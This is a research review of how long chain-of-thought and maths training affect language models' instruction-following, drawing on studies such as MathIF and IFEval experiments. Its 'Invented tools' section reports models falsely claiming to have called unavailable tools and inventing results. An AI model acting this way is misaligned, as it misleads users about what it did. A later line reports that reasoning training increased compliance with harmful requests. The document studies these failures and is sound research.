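Long CoT had a different effect on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The s1.1 dataset has 1,000 questions, mostly maths, with long solutions. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten the solutions to about 419 tokens each and trained the same model on the shortened version.

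| Test | Before | Long solutions | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic) | 65.4 | 73.9 | 59.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 50.0 | 60.6 | 53.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 93.3 | 95.4 | 80.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 26.4 | 37.0 | 21.1 |
| CRUX (predicting what code does) | 69.3 | 65.9 | 52.1 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 87.2 | 87.8 | 85.4 |

Training on long maths solutions improved five of the six scores, and training on short ones lowered five. Response length in other subjects also followed the length of the training solutions. On LogiQA, the model's average response grew from 414 to 3,854 tokens after training on long solutions and shrank to 208 after training on short ones.

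The result seems to conflict with Boizard and colleagues' finding that long maths reasoning harmed performance on general tasks without answer options. But that harm almost disappeared in their 14B model, and their larger models improved on multiple-choice tests. Zhou and colleagues used an even larger model and mostly tested reasoning, where a long response is more likely to help.

None of their tests measured constraint-following. Huan and colleagues also tested s1.1-32B, whose IFEval score had fallen from 79.1 to 52.8. LIMO-32B, which was trained from the same starting model on 817 maths problems with long solutions, improved on all six of the general tests and still scored 75.9 on IFEval. Training on long CoT can therefore improve general reasoning and damage constraint-following in the same model, but the damage varies a lot between datasets.

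### Invented tools

Models that act as agents can call tools, such as a calculator or a weather service, which the developer lists in the prompt. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested whether reasoning training makes a model more likely to pretend that it has a tool. They wrote requests for 296 tools, each of which only that tool could fulfil, and withheld the tool under two conditions:

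- **No tool available:** The user names a tool, but the prompt provides none. For example, the user asks the model to find a restaurant's address with `get_restaurant_address`.
- **Distractor tool:** The user describes a task without naming a tool, and the prompt provides only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

The model should say that the necessary tool is missing. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct instead claimed to have used the restaurant tool and invented an address. DeepSeek-R1 judged the responses. The hallucination rate is the share of responses in which the model invented or misused a tool.

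Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on GSM8K, which involves no tool use. Both hallucination rates rose steadily as maths accuracy improved. The paper shows this result only as a curve, but gives exact rates for RL on tool-use problems and for SFT.

| Model | No tool available | Distractor tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| After RL on tool use, with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% |
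| After RL on tool use, without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (SFT) | 74.3% | 78.7% |

RL without written reasoning raised the rates much less, so the written reasoning probably accounts for most of the increase. IFEval, which measures general constraint-following, fell only slightly, from 62.4 to 59.8. The SFT figure is weaker evidence because Huan and colleagues list Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the distilled model's starting point, so its rates don't show a decline from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

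Larger models show the same pattern at lower rates. With no tool, DeepSeek-V3 hallucinated in 10.8% of cases and its reasoning counterpart R1 in 17.6%. With a distractor, the rates were 33.8% and 42.6%. For Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, the rates for the ordinary and thinking versions were 1.0% and 4.4% with no tool, and 15.5% and 21.3% with a distractor.

Fresh, self-generated data evidently doesn't prevent this problem. The reward may be part of the cause, because every GSM8K question has an answer, so a response that gives no answer always scores zero, while a confident guess sometimes scores a point. Yin and colleagues did not test this explanation. They found that maths RL changed the model's internal representations of tool requests more than those of maths questions, but this doesn't show what caused the hallucinations.

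In the model trained with RL on tool use, a prompt instruction not to use tools that the prompt did not provide lowered the rates only to 87.5% and 98.9%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) lowered them to 55.8% and 71.4%, still higher than before the RL training. DPO trained the model to favour admitting that a tool was missing or calling an available tool correctly over inventing a tool or refusing needlessly. It also reduced the model's reward on ordinary tool-use problems by about a quarter, from 0.45 to 0.34.

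## Following constraints while solving maths problems: MathIF

The experiments described so far measured maths and constraint-following with separate tests. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) combined the two in MathIF, a test in which every prompt contains a maths problem and at least one constraint on the response. (A different Fu led the Flan-T5 experiment.) When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on long maths reasoning, its maths accuracy rose from 13.59% to 23.10%, while the share of MathIF prompts on which it obeyed every constraint fell from 15.95% to 7.86%. Their data support the conclusion that training on maths alone tends to weaken constraint-following. They went further and concluded that the trade-off between reasoning and obedience is inherent, but later researchers have raised both scores in the same model.

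### How MathIF scores a response

MathIF has 420 problems. There are 90 each from GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, and 60 from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The 15 constraints fall into four types:

- **Length:** for example, at most 500 words.
- **Wording:** a required or forbidden keyword, or a set language.
- **Format:** for example, no commas, all capitals or an exact number of bullet points.
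- **Opening and ending:** repeating the request first, closing with a set phrase, or putting the whole response in quotation marks.

A third of the prompts have one constraint, a third have two and a third have three. Fu and colleagues chose the combinations at random after removing incompatible ones, and checked by hand that no constraint contradicted its problem.

A short program checks each constraint. For a prompt with *n* constraints, let *I*(*C*ᵢ) be 1 if the response obeys constraint *i* and 0 if it does not. The two scores are

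$$\text{HAcc} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} I(C_i), \qquad \text{SAcc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(C_i)$$

Hard accuracy (HAcc) is the share of responses that obey every constraint. Soft accuracy (SAcc) is the share of constraints each response obeys, averaged over all prompts. Correctness is a separate score that depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference.

Suppose a prompt gives the problem about Beth's cookies and asks the model to use at most 50 words, avoid commas and finish with "Any other questions?" The model replies: "Four batches of two dozen make 96 cookies, so each of the 16 people gets 6. Any other questions?" The answer is correct, and the response has 19 words and the required ending, but it has a comma after "cookies". Hard accuracy is 1 × 0 × 1 = 0, soft accuracy is 2/3 and correctness is 1.

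Hard accuracy can be low even when a model obeys most constraints. A model that obeyed each constraint 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get full credit on only 51% of prompts with three constraints. In practice, three constraints were not always harder than two, and Qwen3-14B's hard accuracy was 40.71% with two and 47.86% with three. MathIF has only 15 different combinations of three constraints, so they may include easier constraints.

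### Scores of 23 reasoning models

Fu and colleagues tested 23 public models. Hard accuracy ranged from 7.62% to 50.71%, so even the best model broke at least one constraint on almost half of the prompts. The table shows eight of the models. Its last two columns give correctness on the same problems without and with the constraints.

| Model | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Correct, no constraints | Correct, with constraints |
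|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.71 | 67.06 | 71.43 | 64.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.05 | 61.43 | 68.10 | 58.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.81 | 62.82 | 72.62 | 70.00 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.43 | 61.07 | 71.19 | 54.05 |
| s1-32B | 20.95 | 41.78 | 62.86 | 60.95 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.14 | 36.62 | 52.86 | 31.67 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.47 | 35.52 | 65.48 | 67.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 7.62 | 21.39 | 44.05 | 44.29 |

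Model size alone explains little of the difference in how well models obeyed constraints. Qwen3-4B obeyed them slightly more often than R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which has over 15 times as many parameters. The difficulty of the maths often mattered more than size. Qwen3-32B obeyed every constraint on 73.33% of GSM8K prompts but on only 18.33% of the harder AIME prompts.

These scores come from models that had already been through reasoning training, so they cannot show whether that training made the models worse at following instructions. For three of the models, Fu and colleagues also ran IFEval on the instruction-tuned model that the developers had started from. Scores fell from 90.38 to 78.74 for R1-Distill-Llama-70B, from 80.96 to 58.04 for s1-32B, and from 80.03 to 57.11 for OlympicCoder-32B, a model trained for programming contests. These are clear losses, but the three developers used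 different data and methods, so a controlled experiment is needed to find the cause.

### Three kinds of training on four models

For their own experiment, Fu and colleagues had the reasoning model QwQ-32B answer about 40,000 maths questions from the DeepScaleR dataset. They discarded wrong answers and any reasoning longer than 8,192 tokens, which left 18,000 examples of long CoT. They then trained two general base models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and two versions that had been pretrained on extra maths text.

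Each student was trained in three separate ways: SFT on the 18,000 examples, SFT followed by RL, and RL alone. RL rewarded correct final answers. A variant of RL alone added a reward of 0.1 for using the markers that separate thinking from the answer.

Each cell shows hard accuracy on MathIF, followed by average accuracy on five maths tests without added constraints.

| Model | Before | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL alone | RL with format reward |
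|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 / 1.21 | 7.86 / 4.20 | 7.86 / 12.54 | 9.52 / 14.58 | 10.95 / 11.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 / 13.59 | 7.86 / 23.10 | 7.62 / 32.82 | 10.48 / 28.39 | 14.52 / 24.80 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 / 18.91 | 7.86 / 14.39 | 7.14 / 24.71 | 8.33 / 24.88 | 7.62 / 23.95 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 / 20.68 | 8.09 / 29.11 | 8.57 / 40.65 | 7.85 / 32.61 | 7.86 / 32.66 |

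Only Qwen2.5-7B had a large drop. After SFT, it obeyed every constraint on 33 of 420 prompts, down from 67. The other three models each did so on six to nine fewer prompts after SFT, which may be due to chance. RL alone harmed the 7B model less than SFT did, consistent with Huan and colleagues' results, but it still lowered hard accuracy by about a third.

SFT also lowered the maths accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 18.91% to 14.39%, so this model cannot have traded instruction-following for better maths. Long reasoning may have been too hard for such a small model to imitate. Boizard and colleagues likewise found that their smallest student got worse at maths after training on long maths reasoning. Context length may have added to the problem. Some of the models that Fu and colleagues trained could originally handle only 4,096 tokens, and the team had to extend that limit to fit the longer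 examples.

The format reward limited the loss in the two general models. With it, Qwen2.5-7B ended at 14.52% instead of 10.48%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B finished slightly above its starting score. Both gained less in maths than with the plain reward. The markers may have helped by keeping the reasoning out of the answer, where it could break a word limit or a ban on commas. Alternatively, these models may have changed less in training. The format reward made almost no difference to the two maths models.

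### Scores near the floor

Twelve of the 16 trained models ended with a hard accuracy between 7.1% and 8.6%, although they differed in size, pretraining and training method. This suggests that hard accuracy has a floor, since a model that ignored constraints completely would still obey some by accident. Many ordinary solutions avoid a forbidden word or exceed a minimum length.

If the floor is around 8%, three of the four models started within about two points of it, so their scores could barely fall. Their small losses are therefore weak evidence either that maths training does little harm to constraint-following or that it always does harm. The 7B model started higher, but it was also a base model and broke at least one constraint on 84% of prompts. Instruction-tuned models would have been a better starting point, as the much larger drops on IFEval show.

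Responses that were cut off may also have lowered the scores. Fu and colleagues limited every response to 16,384 tokens and do not report how many reached that limit. A model that is still reasoning at the limit cannot write a required closing phrase or the second of two quotation marks. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *RAIN-Merging* that if a model never writes the marker that ends its thinking, its reasoning can be mistaken for the answer and break a length limit. A violation of this kind would show that the model failed to finish, which is a different fault from forgetting an instruction.

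### The distance explanation

Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning harms constraint-following because it puts thousands of tokens between the constraint in the prompt and the start of the answer. They propose that this distance dilutes the model's attention to the constraint.

Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it writes the next one. In simplified form, token *j* gets the weight

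$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

where *s* is a score for how relevant each earlier token is. The weights add up to 1, so every new token competes for a share. Suppose that a constraint takes up 20 tokens of a 100-token prompt and that all tokens have the same score. The constraint gets 20% of the weight at the end of the prompt, but only about 0.25% after 8,000 tokens of reasoning.

Real models score some tokens higher than others. In this example, raising the scores of the constraint's tokens by about 4.6 would restore their 20% share. A model can therefore avoid dilution if it learns to attend to the constraint, but training on maths questions without constraints does not encourage this.

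Fu and colleagues checked whether models follow constraints less well when their reasoning is longer, though they did not measure attention. They sorted three models' responses into six groups by reasoning length, and both accuracy scores fell as length increased. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because harder problems also lead to longer reasoning. The researchers then ran three experiments that changed the length or the distance directly.

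The researchers made R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reason for longer on the GSM8K part of MathIF by adding the word "Wait" each time it tried to stop, between two and eight times per problem. Soft accuracy fell steadily as the number of additions rose, though the paper shows this only as a curve. The problems stayed the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the decline. However, a small model that has already solved an easy problem may start to ramble when forced to continue, and that could harm its answer regardless of how far the answer is from the constraints.

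**Capping the length during RL.** The researchers trained the same model further with RL on maths, using different limits on response length. They cut off any response that went over the limit and gave it no reward.

| Limit in training | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.14 | 36.62 | 36.13 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05 | 39.88 | 28.73 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43 | 36.75 | 36.32 |
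| 4,000 tokens | 16.91 | 35.87 | 40.03 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29 | 34.13 | 39.82 |

The tightest token limit gave the best constraint-following and the worst maths, and the loosest gave the worst constraint-following. The pattern was less regular in between. Hard accuracy was slightly higher at 4,000 tokens than at 2,000, and going from 4,000 to 8,000 lowered it without improving maths. The highest and lowest hard accuracy scores differed by 20 prompts out of 420.

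Teaching a model to control the length of its reasoning doesn't have to make it worse at maths. L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max, one of the 23 public models, learned to do this through RL. It scored higher than R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is the same size, on both hard accuracy (19.76% against 17.14%) and MathIF's problems without constraints (55.48% against 52.86%).

In the third experiment, the researchers added "Wait" at the end of the reasoning and then repeated the constraint just before the answer. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, while its correctness fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. It obeyed every constraint on 65 more prompts but solved 26 fewer problems. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's hard accuracy rose from 17.14% to 21.66%, and its correctness fell from 31.67% to 22.38%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's soft accuracy barely rose, from 32.26% to 33.14%, but its correctness fell from 51.90% to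 30.00%.

The gain for Qwen3-32B is the best evidence that distance matters, because the reasoning was no shorter than before. But repetition also adds emphasis, and a reminder might work just as well at the start of the reasoning. Testing a reminder there would separate the effects of distance and emphasis. The fall in correctness could also come from the interruption itself. Inserting an unrelated sentence in the same place would test this.

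The distance between the constraint and the answer cannot fully explain the losses after training. When Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on maths solutions written with thinking off, its IFEval score fell as much as it did after training on long reasoning. Repeating the constraint is still an easy remedy for a developer who would give up a few points of maths accuracy to get the right format.

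### Whether one ability costs the other

Among the 23 models, those with higher hard accuracy also tend to have higher correctness without constraints (the correlation, calculated from the published scores, is about +0.77). An inherent conflict between reasoning and constraint-following would tend to produce the opposite pattern. The four Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters rank high on both measures, and Qwen3-14B has the highest hard accuracy and nearly the highest correctness. Larger size and more thorough training can improve both abilities, so the positive correlation doesn't rule out some conflict within a single model, but it does show that developers can overcome whatever conflict there is.

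Fu and colleagues also looked for a conflict within individual models by sorting each response according to whether its answer was correct and whether it obeyed every constraint. These are the results for Qwen3-0.6B, as percentages of all prompts.

| | Obeyed every constraint | Broke at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.81 | 23.33 |
| Incorrect | 19.05 | 48.81 |

The MathIF paper takes the small share of responses that succeeded at both as a sign that models often sacrifice one goal for the other. But two difficult goals will rarely be met together even if they are unrelated. The model was correct on 32.14% of prompts and obeyed the constraints on 27.86%, so if the two were independent, it would do both on 0.3214 × 0.2786, or 8.95%, of prompts, which is almost exactly the observed share. Its correct responses also obeyed the constraints about as often (27%) as its incorrect ones (28%).

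R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B obeyed every constraint in 23% of its correct responses and 15% of its incorrect ones. Easy problems make it easier both to find the answer and to obey the constraints, which could hide a small conflict between the two among problems of equal difficulty. But the paper's claim that models are more likely to break constraints when they solve the problem is not true of either model.

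Adding constraints lowered correctness in 21 of the 23 models, which is better evidence of interference. But the models that followed constraints most often did not lose the most correct answers. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B followed every constraint on only 17% of prompts and lost 40% of its correct answers, whereas Qwen3-32B did so on 44% and lost less than 4%. Some of the lost answers may also have been right but marked wrong, since marking requires an exact match and a constraint can change how the model writes its answer.

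### Training both abilities together

The strongest evidence against an inherent trade-off comes from Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*. They trained Qwen3-0.6B with RL on maths problems with added constraints, and used both the maths answer and the constraints as feedback. They compared three ways of combining these checks:

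- **All or nothing:** A response earns a reward only if it passes every check.
- **Pass rate:** The reward is the share of checks passed.
- **Pareto ranking:** One response ranks above another only if it passes every check that the other passes, and at least one more.

The Pareto ranking places a correct answer with a forbidden comma above a wrong answer that also has one, but neither above nor below a wrong answer without one. Training therefore doesn't require a set weight for correctness relative to following the constraint.

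The table shows results on MathIF, in per cent.

| Training | Thinking | Hard accuracy | Correct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | on | 25.2 | 25.0 | 6.2 |
| All or nothing | on | 41.9 | 27.1 | 22.6 |
| Pass rate | on | 70.5 | 38.8 | 30.7 |
| Pareto ranking | on | 78.1 | 40.2 | 33.8 |
| None | off | 31.2 | 13.8 | 5.7 |
| All or nothing | off | 55.7 | 31.4 | 20.2 |
| Pass rate | off | 76.0 | 27.1 | 19.3 |
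| Pareto ranking | off | 81.4 | 26.9 | 21.4 |

All three methods raised both abilities, with thinking on or off. A model with 0.6 billion parameters ended with a far higher hard accuracy than any of the 23 models had in 2025, and it kept its thinking section. With thinking off, the all-or-nothing reward gave the most correct answers. The Pareto ranking scored 4.5 points lower than that on correctness but 25.7 points higher on hard accuracy, and both models were still far better at maths than at the start.

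The training closely resembled the test, so these results do not show how well the model would follow constraints in a letter or a summary. Yamashita and colleagues gave no credit for constraints when the thinking section never closed, so part of the gain with thinking on may come from more responses finishing. Their main comparison also has no model rewarded only for correct answers, which would show whether practising constraints makes a model worse at maths.

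Training a model to follow constraints in broader requests also left its reasoning mostly intact. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) used RL on requests with up to five constraints, mixed with maths and science questions. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's IFEval score rose from 61.7 to 71.7, and its average on six knowledge and reasoning tests stayed at 52.0. Its scores on the two AIME tests fell by 1.3 and 2.7 points, while its scores on the other four rose slightly.

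Huang and colleagues improved the same reasoning model without further training. They subtracted a base model's parameters from those of its instruction-tuned version and added an adjusted form of the difference to the reasoning model. The adjustment protected the markers around the thinking section, because merging without it left 6.4% of IFEval responses without a closing marker. On MathIF, hard accuracy rose from 25.86% to 35.10% and correctness from 53.81% to 54.76%. The share of responses that succeeded at both rose from 12.62% to 20.48%. The merge closed only part of the gap in hard accuracy with the instruction-tuned model, which scored 48.81%.

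Gains in instruction-following can still lower performance on the task itself, as Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*. They wanted models to follow instructions in their reasoning as well as their answers, to keep private details out of the reasoning. They trained two small sets of added parameters, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, and switched between them when the reasoning ended. On MathIF without the GSM8K problems, the share of constraints obeyed in Qwen3-8B's answers rose from 59.9% to 76.4%, scored by a looser rule than the original. The set trained for answers reached only 61.2% when used throughout, so most of the gain depended on changing the reasoning too.

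The source of the training text may account for some of these side effects. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) describes correcting only the parts of a model's own reasoning that broke an instruction, then training the model on the corrected text. Qwen3 learned to follow the instructions, with limited loss of performance on other tasks. Training on complete reasoning by GPT-5 did more harm, which the paper attributes to differences in how the two models reason.

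Rewarding a model for obeying constraints can also reduce the quality of its open-ended answers. To limit this, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) combines two signals in the constraint stage of its thinking model's RL, one that is 1 if the response obeys the constraints and 0 if not, and a score from a model of human preferences, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

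## The same maths problems with and without reasoning traces

Ren and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of long reasoning, which requires two training sets that differ in nothing else. (A different Ren led *Beyond the Trade-off*.) They trained base models on 20,480 maths problems with the teacher's full reasoning, and trained fresh copies on the same problems and final solutions with the reasoning removed. Qwen3-14B's IFEval score rose from 64.2 to 68.9 with the reasoning and to 71.7 without it. InternLM2.5-20B's score fell from 51.1 to 46.9 with the reasoning, which was also lower than its score without it. Training on the reasoning also made models much more likely to comply with harmful requests.

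### Design

For each problem, Ren and colleagues kept one correct response of at most 16,384 tokens from the teacher, Qwen3-32B. For the second dataset, they deleted the thinking section and left the short worked solution unchanged. In the experiments by Boizard and by Huan, the teacher wrote a separate answer for each version, so the final solutions could differ too.

The main students were the base models Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and InternLM2.5-20B. Each trained for eight passes over the data, or 640 steps. On IFEval, Ren and colleagues removed the thinking section before marking and measured the share of individual requirements that a model met. On AlpacaEval, they replaced the usual win rate with a score from a reward model, which is trained to predict how much people would like an answer. This score has no natural zero and can be negative, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

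| Model | Training data | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 64.2 | 0.53 |
| | With reasoning | 95.1 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 1.42 |
| | Solution only | 82.4 | 17.0 | 71.7 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 76.8 | 12.0 | 54.8 | −0.13 |
| | With reasoning | 90.1 | 47.7 | 56.6 | 0.92 |
| | Solution only | 77.4 | 13.3 | 63.7 | 1.85 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | None | 53.7 | 1.7 | 51.1 | −0.84 |
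| | With reasoning | 80.3 | 16.7 | 46.9 | 0.93 |
| | Solution only | 57.9 | 5.0 | 52.6 | 1.23 |

### The cost against the alternative

The long reasoning accounts for nearly all of the gain in competition maths. Compared with training on the solution-only data, training on the long reasoning lowered IFEval scores by 2.8 points for Qwen3-14B, 7.1 for Qwen3-8B and 5.7 for InternLM.

The smallest of these gaps could be partly chance. Ren and colleagues repeated the 14B training with reasoning three times. The standard deviation of the IFEval scores was 0.7 points at the end of training, but as high as 2.6 at earlier checkpoints. They did not repeat the solution-only training. But they also trained 4B and 1.7B versions of Qwen3 on both datasets, and in all five models the solution-only data led to better scores on both IFEval and AlpacaEval.

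The maths solutions came from an instruction-tuned teacher, and a base model can learn from them how to give an orderly answer and then stop, which may explain why they also improve its answers to everyday requests. Before training, Qwen3-14B's responses on IFEval averaged 3,700 tokens, with a limit of 32,768. If the responses that ended normally averaged 500 tokens, about one in ten must have run on to the limit. After solution-only training, the average was 582 tokens.

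The dataset with reasoning contains the same solutions, but they make up a much smaller share of its text. After training, Qwen3-14B's responses to MATH500 averaged about 5,300 tokens with reasoning and 815 without. If the training targets had similar proportions, the solution made up only about 15% of each long target. Part of the gap in instruction-following may therefore come from diluting the solutions, rather than from any harm done by the reasoning. Ren and colleagues did not test this, but it could be tested by giving the solution tokens more weight in the loss.

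### Eleven base models against their starting scores

Ren and colleagues trained eleven base models on the data with reasoning, and IFEval scores ended higher in five and lower in six. These results are more mixed than their statement that IFEval is among the tests on which models eventually surpass their starting scores. Qwen3-14B did surpass its starting score, and its gain of 4.7 points was the largest. The largest loss was in IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, which fell from 55.2 to 42.3 while its MATH500 score rose from 74.5 to 92.9. Five of the eleven changes were smaller than two points, so they may be noise.

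AlpacaEval scores, by contrast, rose in all eleven models. Training on long maths reasoning therefore improved the quality of these base models' open-ended answers much more reliably than it improved their ability to follow constraints.

The subject of the reasoning may also matter. After training on 20,480 programming problems with long reasoning by QwQ-32B, Qwen3-14B scored 73.7 on IFEval, two points higher than after training on maths solutions without reasoning. The questions and the teacher both changed, so the cause is unclear, but a model can evidently learn from long reasoning and still follow constraints well.

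### The dip and the recovery

The results above come from the end of training, and scores earlier in training look very different. This table shows the average of three training runs for Qwen3-14B on the maths data with reasoning.

| Passes over the data | MATH500 | IFEval | AlpacaEval score | IFEval response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 64.2 | 0.53 | 3,700 |
| 1/8 | 79.3 | 59.4 | 0.68 | 4,300 |
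| 1/4 | 68.2 | 35.6 | −1.94 | 28,300 |
| 1/2 | 88.1 | 45.4 | −0.30 | 14,000 |
| 1 | 90.6 | 58.2 | 0.53 | 8,900 |
| 2 | 93.4 | 61.7 | 1.03 | 6,900 |
| 4 | 94.9 | 65.9 | 1.32 | 4,200 |
| 6 | 94.9 | 69.6 | 1.38 | 3,800 |
| 8 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 1.49 | 3,800 |

The IFEval score fell by almost 29 points in the first quarter of a pass and took about four passes to return to its starting level. A team that stopped after one pass would have reported better maths and worse constraint-following, as Huan and colleagues did after their short training.

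Responses lengthened as scores fell and shortened as scores recovered, and Ren and colleagues propose response length as a sign of how far training has progressed. When scores were lowest, IFEval responses averaged 28,300 tokens. If the responses that finished averaged 4,000 tokens, more than four fifths of all responses hit the token limit. The model scored poorly at that stage because it rarely reached an answer, not because it had lost the ability to interpret instructions such as "use no commas".

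MATH500 scores fell much less, although responses also averaged about 22,700 tokens at that point. A marking program can find a correct result in an unfinished response, but not a required closing phrase, which has to come at the end. Failing to stop may not explain the whole dip, because AlpacaEval scores also fell sharply even though responses there averaged only about 3,300 tokens.

A plausible reason a model would learn to keep reasoning before it learns to stop is that it gets far more practice at continuing. A long target contains many phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" but only one marker that ends the thinking section.

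Ren and colleagues also looked at how the model's reasoning changed during training. Halfway through the first pass, the model tried to solve a geometry problem and derived an unmanageable equation. It wrote several times that it was stuck, but never changed its approach and ran out of tokens. After eight passes, it made an arithmetic slip on the same problem, but found the mistake by solving the problem a second way and comparing the results.

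The solution-only data caused no comparable drop at the checkpoints that Ren and colleagues published. After half a pass through the data, all four Qwen3 models were already above their starting IFEval scores. But there is no published result for a quarter of a pass, when the drop with reasoning traces was largest.

### Repeated examples and longer training

The recovery might require repeated exposure to the same examples, or just more training steps. Ren and colleagues compared three 640-step training schedules on Qwen3-14B. The batch size is the number of examples the model processes in one step.

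| Examples | Passes | Batch size | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 8 | 256 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 1.42 |
| About 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7 | 63.4 | 1.10 |
| 20,480 | 1 | 32 | 48.0 | 59.8 | 0.93 |

The two schedules with a batch size of 32 process the same total number of examples. Training on 2,500 problems eight times gave scores 13.7 points higher on AIME and 3.6 higher on IFEval than training on 20,480 problems once, though the IFEval difference is not much larger than the variation between runs. Neither schedule brought IFEval back to its starting score of 64.2, so Qwen3-14B's gain depended on both repetition and more training.

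More training does not keep helping. After 16 passes, the IFEval score ended at 65.6, or 60.9 with a constant learning rate. When Ren and colleagues also doubled the learning rate, IFEval fell to 49.5, AIME dropped from a peak of 56.7 to 37.0, and responses became longer again. The model therefore improves on its starting point only within a certain range of training schedules.

Within that range, SFT can match RL at following constraints. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with RL on the same problems for the same number of steps, using two versions of the reward for correct formatting. The RL models scored 65.9 and 69.7 on IFEval, compared with 68.9 for SFT. On AIME, a maths benchmark, SFT scored 66.0 and RL scored less than 20. These results show that SFT doesn't always produce the large gap that Huan and colleagues found. They don't establish that SFT is the better method, because Ren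 and colleagues did not match the total computation and RL results depend heavily on how developers set up the reward.

### Solutions of poor quality

A much larger loss came from data without long reasoning. NuminaMath, a public collection, has human-written solutions to the same problems. The solutions are usually short, and some skip steps.

| Model | IFEval before | NuminaMath solutions | Teacher's solutions, no reasoning |
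|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 64.2 | 52.8 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.8 | 37.8 | 63.7 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 51.1 | 39.1 | 52.6 |

The choice between two kinds of short solution changed Qwen3-14B's score by 18.9 points, nearly seven times as much as removing the long reasoning did. Training on NuminaMath also lowered MATH500 scores in all three models and cut Qwen3-14B's score on LiveCodeBench, the programming test, from 37.5 to 20.4.

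Ren and colleagues attribute this to data quality. The two sets of solutions also have different sources, since people wrote one and a chatbot wrote the other. A Qwen3 student may learn more easily from the chatbot's solutions because the chatbot belongs to the same model family, but InternLM, which is from a different family, shows the same pattern. Response length is also a clue, since after training on NuminaMath, Qwen3-14B averaged about 560 tokens on maths problems but 4,700 on IFEval. Many of the IFEval responses probably never stopped, because the model had learned to write short solutions to maths problems but not to end other kinds of answer.

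Whether CoT data appears to harm instruction-following depends on which solutions the long reasoning is compared with. For Qwen3-14B, training on the long reasoning gives an IFEval score 16 points higher than training on NuminaMath's solutions, but 3 points lower than training on the teacher's own solutions.

### An arithmetic game

Models may learn general habits from long reasoning on any subject, such as trying an approach, checking it and backtracking. To test this, Ren and colleagues had Qwen3-32B play the number game Countdown. The model's reasoning on 20,000 puzzles contains a lot of trial and error but almost no mathematical knowledge.

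Training on the puzzles raised Qwen3-14B's score from 77.8 to 91.5 on MATH500 and from 14.7 to 41.7 on AIME. Training on real maths problems with the reasoning removed gave scores of only 82.4 and 17.0. InternLM barely improved at maths, going from 53.7 to 54.5 on MATH500. Ren and colleagues conclude that a model can reuse these habits only if it already knows enough maths. Alternatively, Qwen3 may have already seen examples of long reasoning during pretraining, and the puzzles may only have prompted it to reason that way. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

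IFEval scores fell in all five models trained on the puzzles, including drops of 2.9 points in Qwen3-14B, 2.5 in Qwen3-8B and 11.5 in InternLM. The habits that helped the models with maths did not help them follow constraints, even though checking a draft against a word limit is also a form of verification. The puzzles gave the models no practice at checking the form of an answer.

### Model size

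Smaller models got less out of the reasoning and had more trouble finishing. The table compares the four Qwen3 models on IFEval.

| Parameters | Score before | Score with reasoning | Score, solution only | Tokens with reasoning | Tokens, solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 35.0 | 33.7 | 40.6 | 10,500 | 657 |
| 4B | 49.2 | 47.7 | 55.9 | 7,500 | 745 |
| 8B | 54.8 | 56.6 | 63.7 | 4,900 | 624 |
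| 14B | 64.2 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 3,900 | 582 |

Training on solutions alone improved models of every size by 5 to 9 points. With reasoning traces included, the two smaller models got slightly worse and the two larger ones improved. Even after eight passes, the 1.7B model's responses were still so long that many must have hit the token limit. On one number problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated dozens of times that it should check them, until it ran out of tokens.

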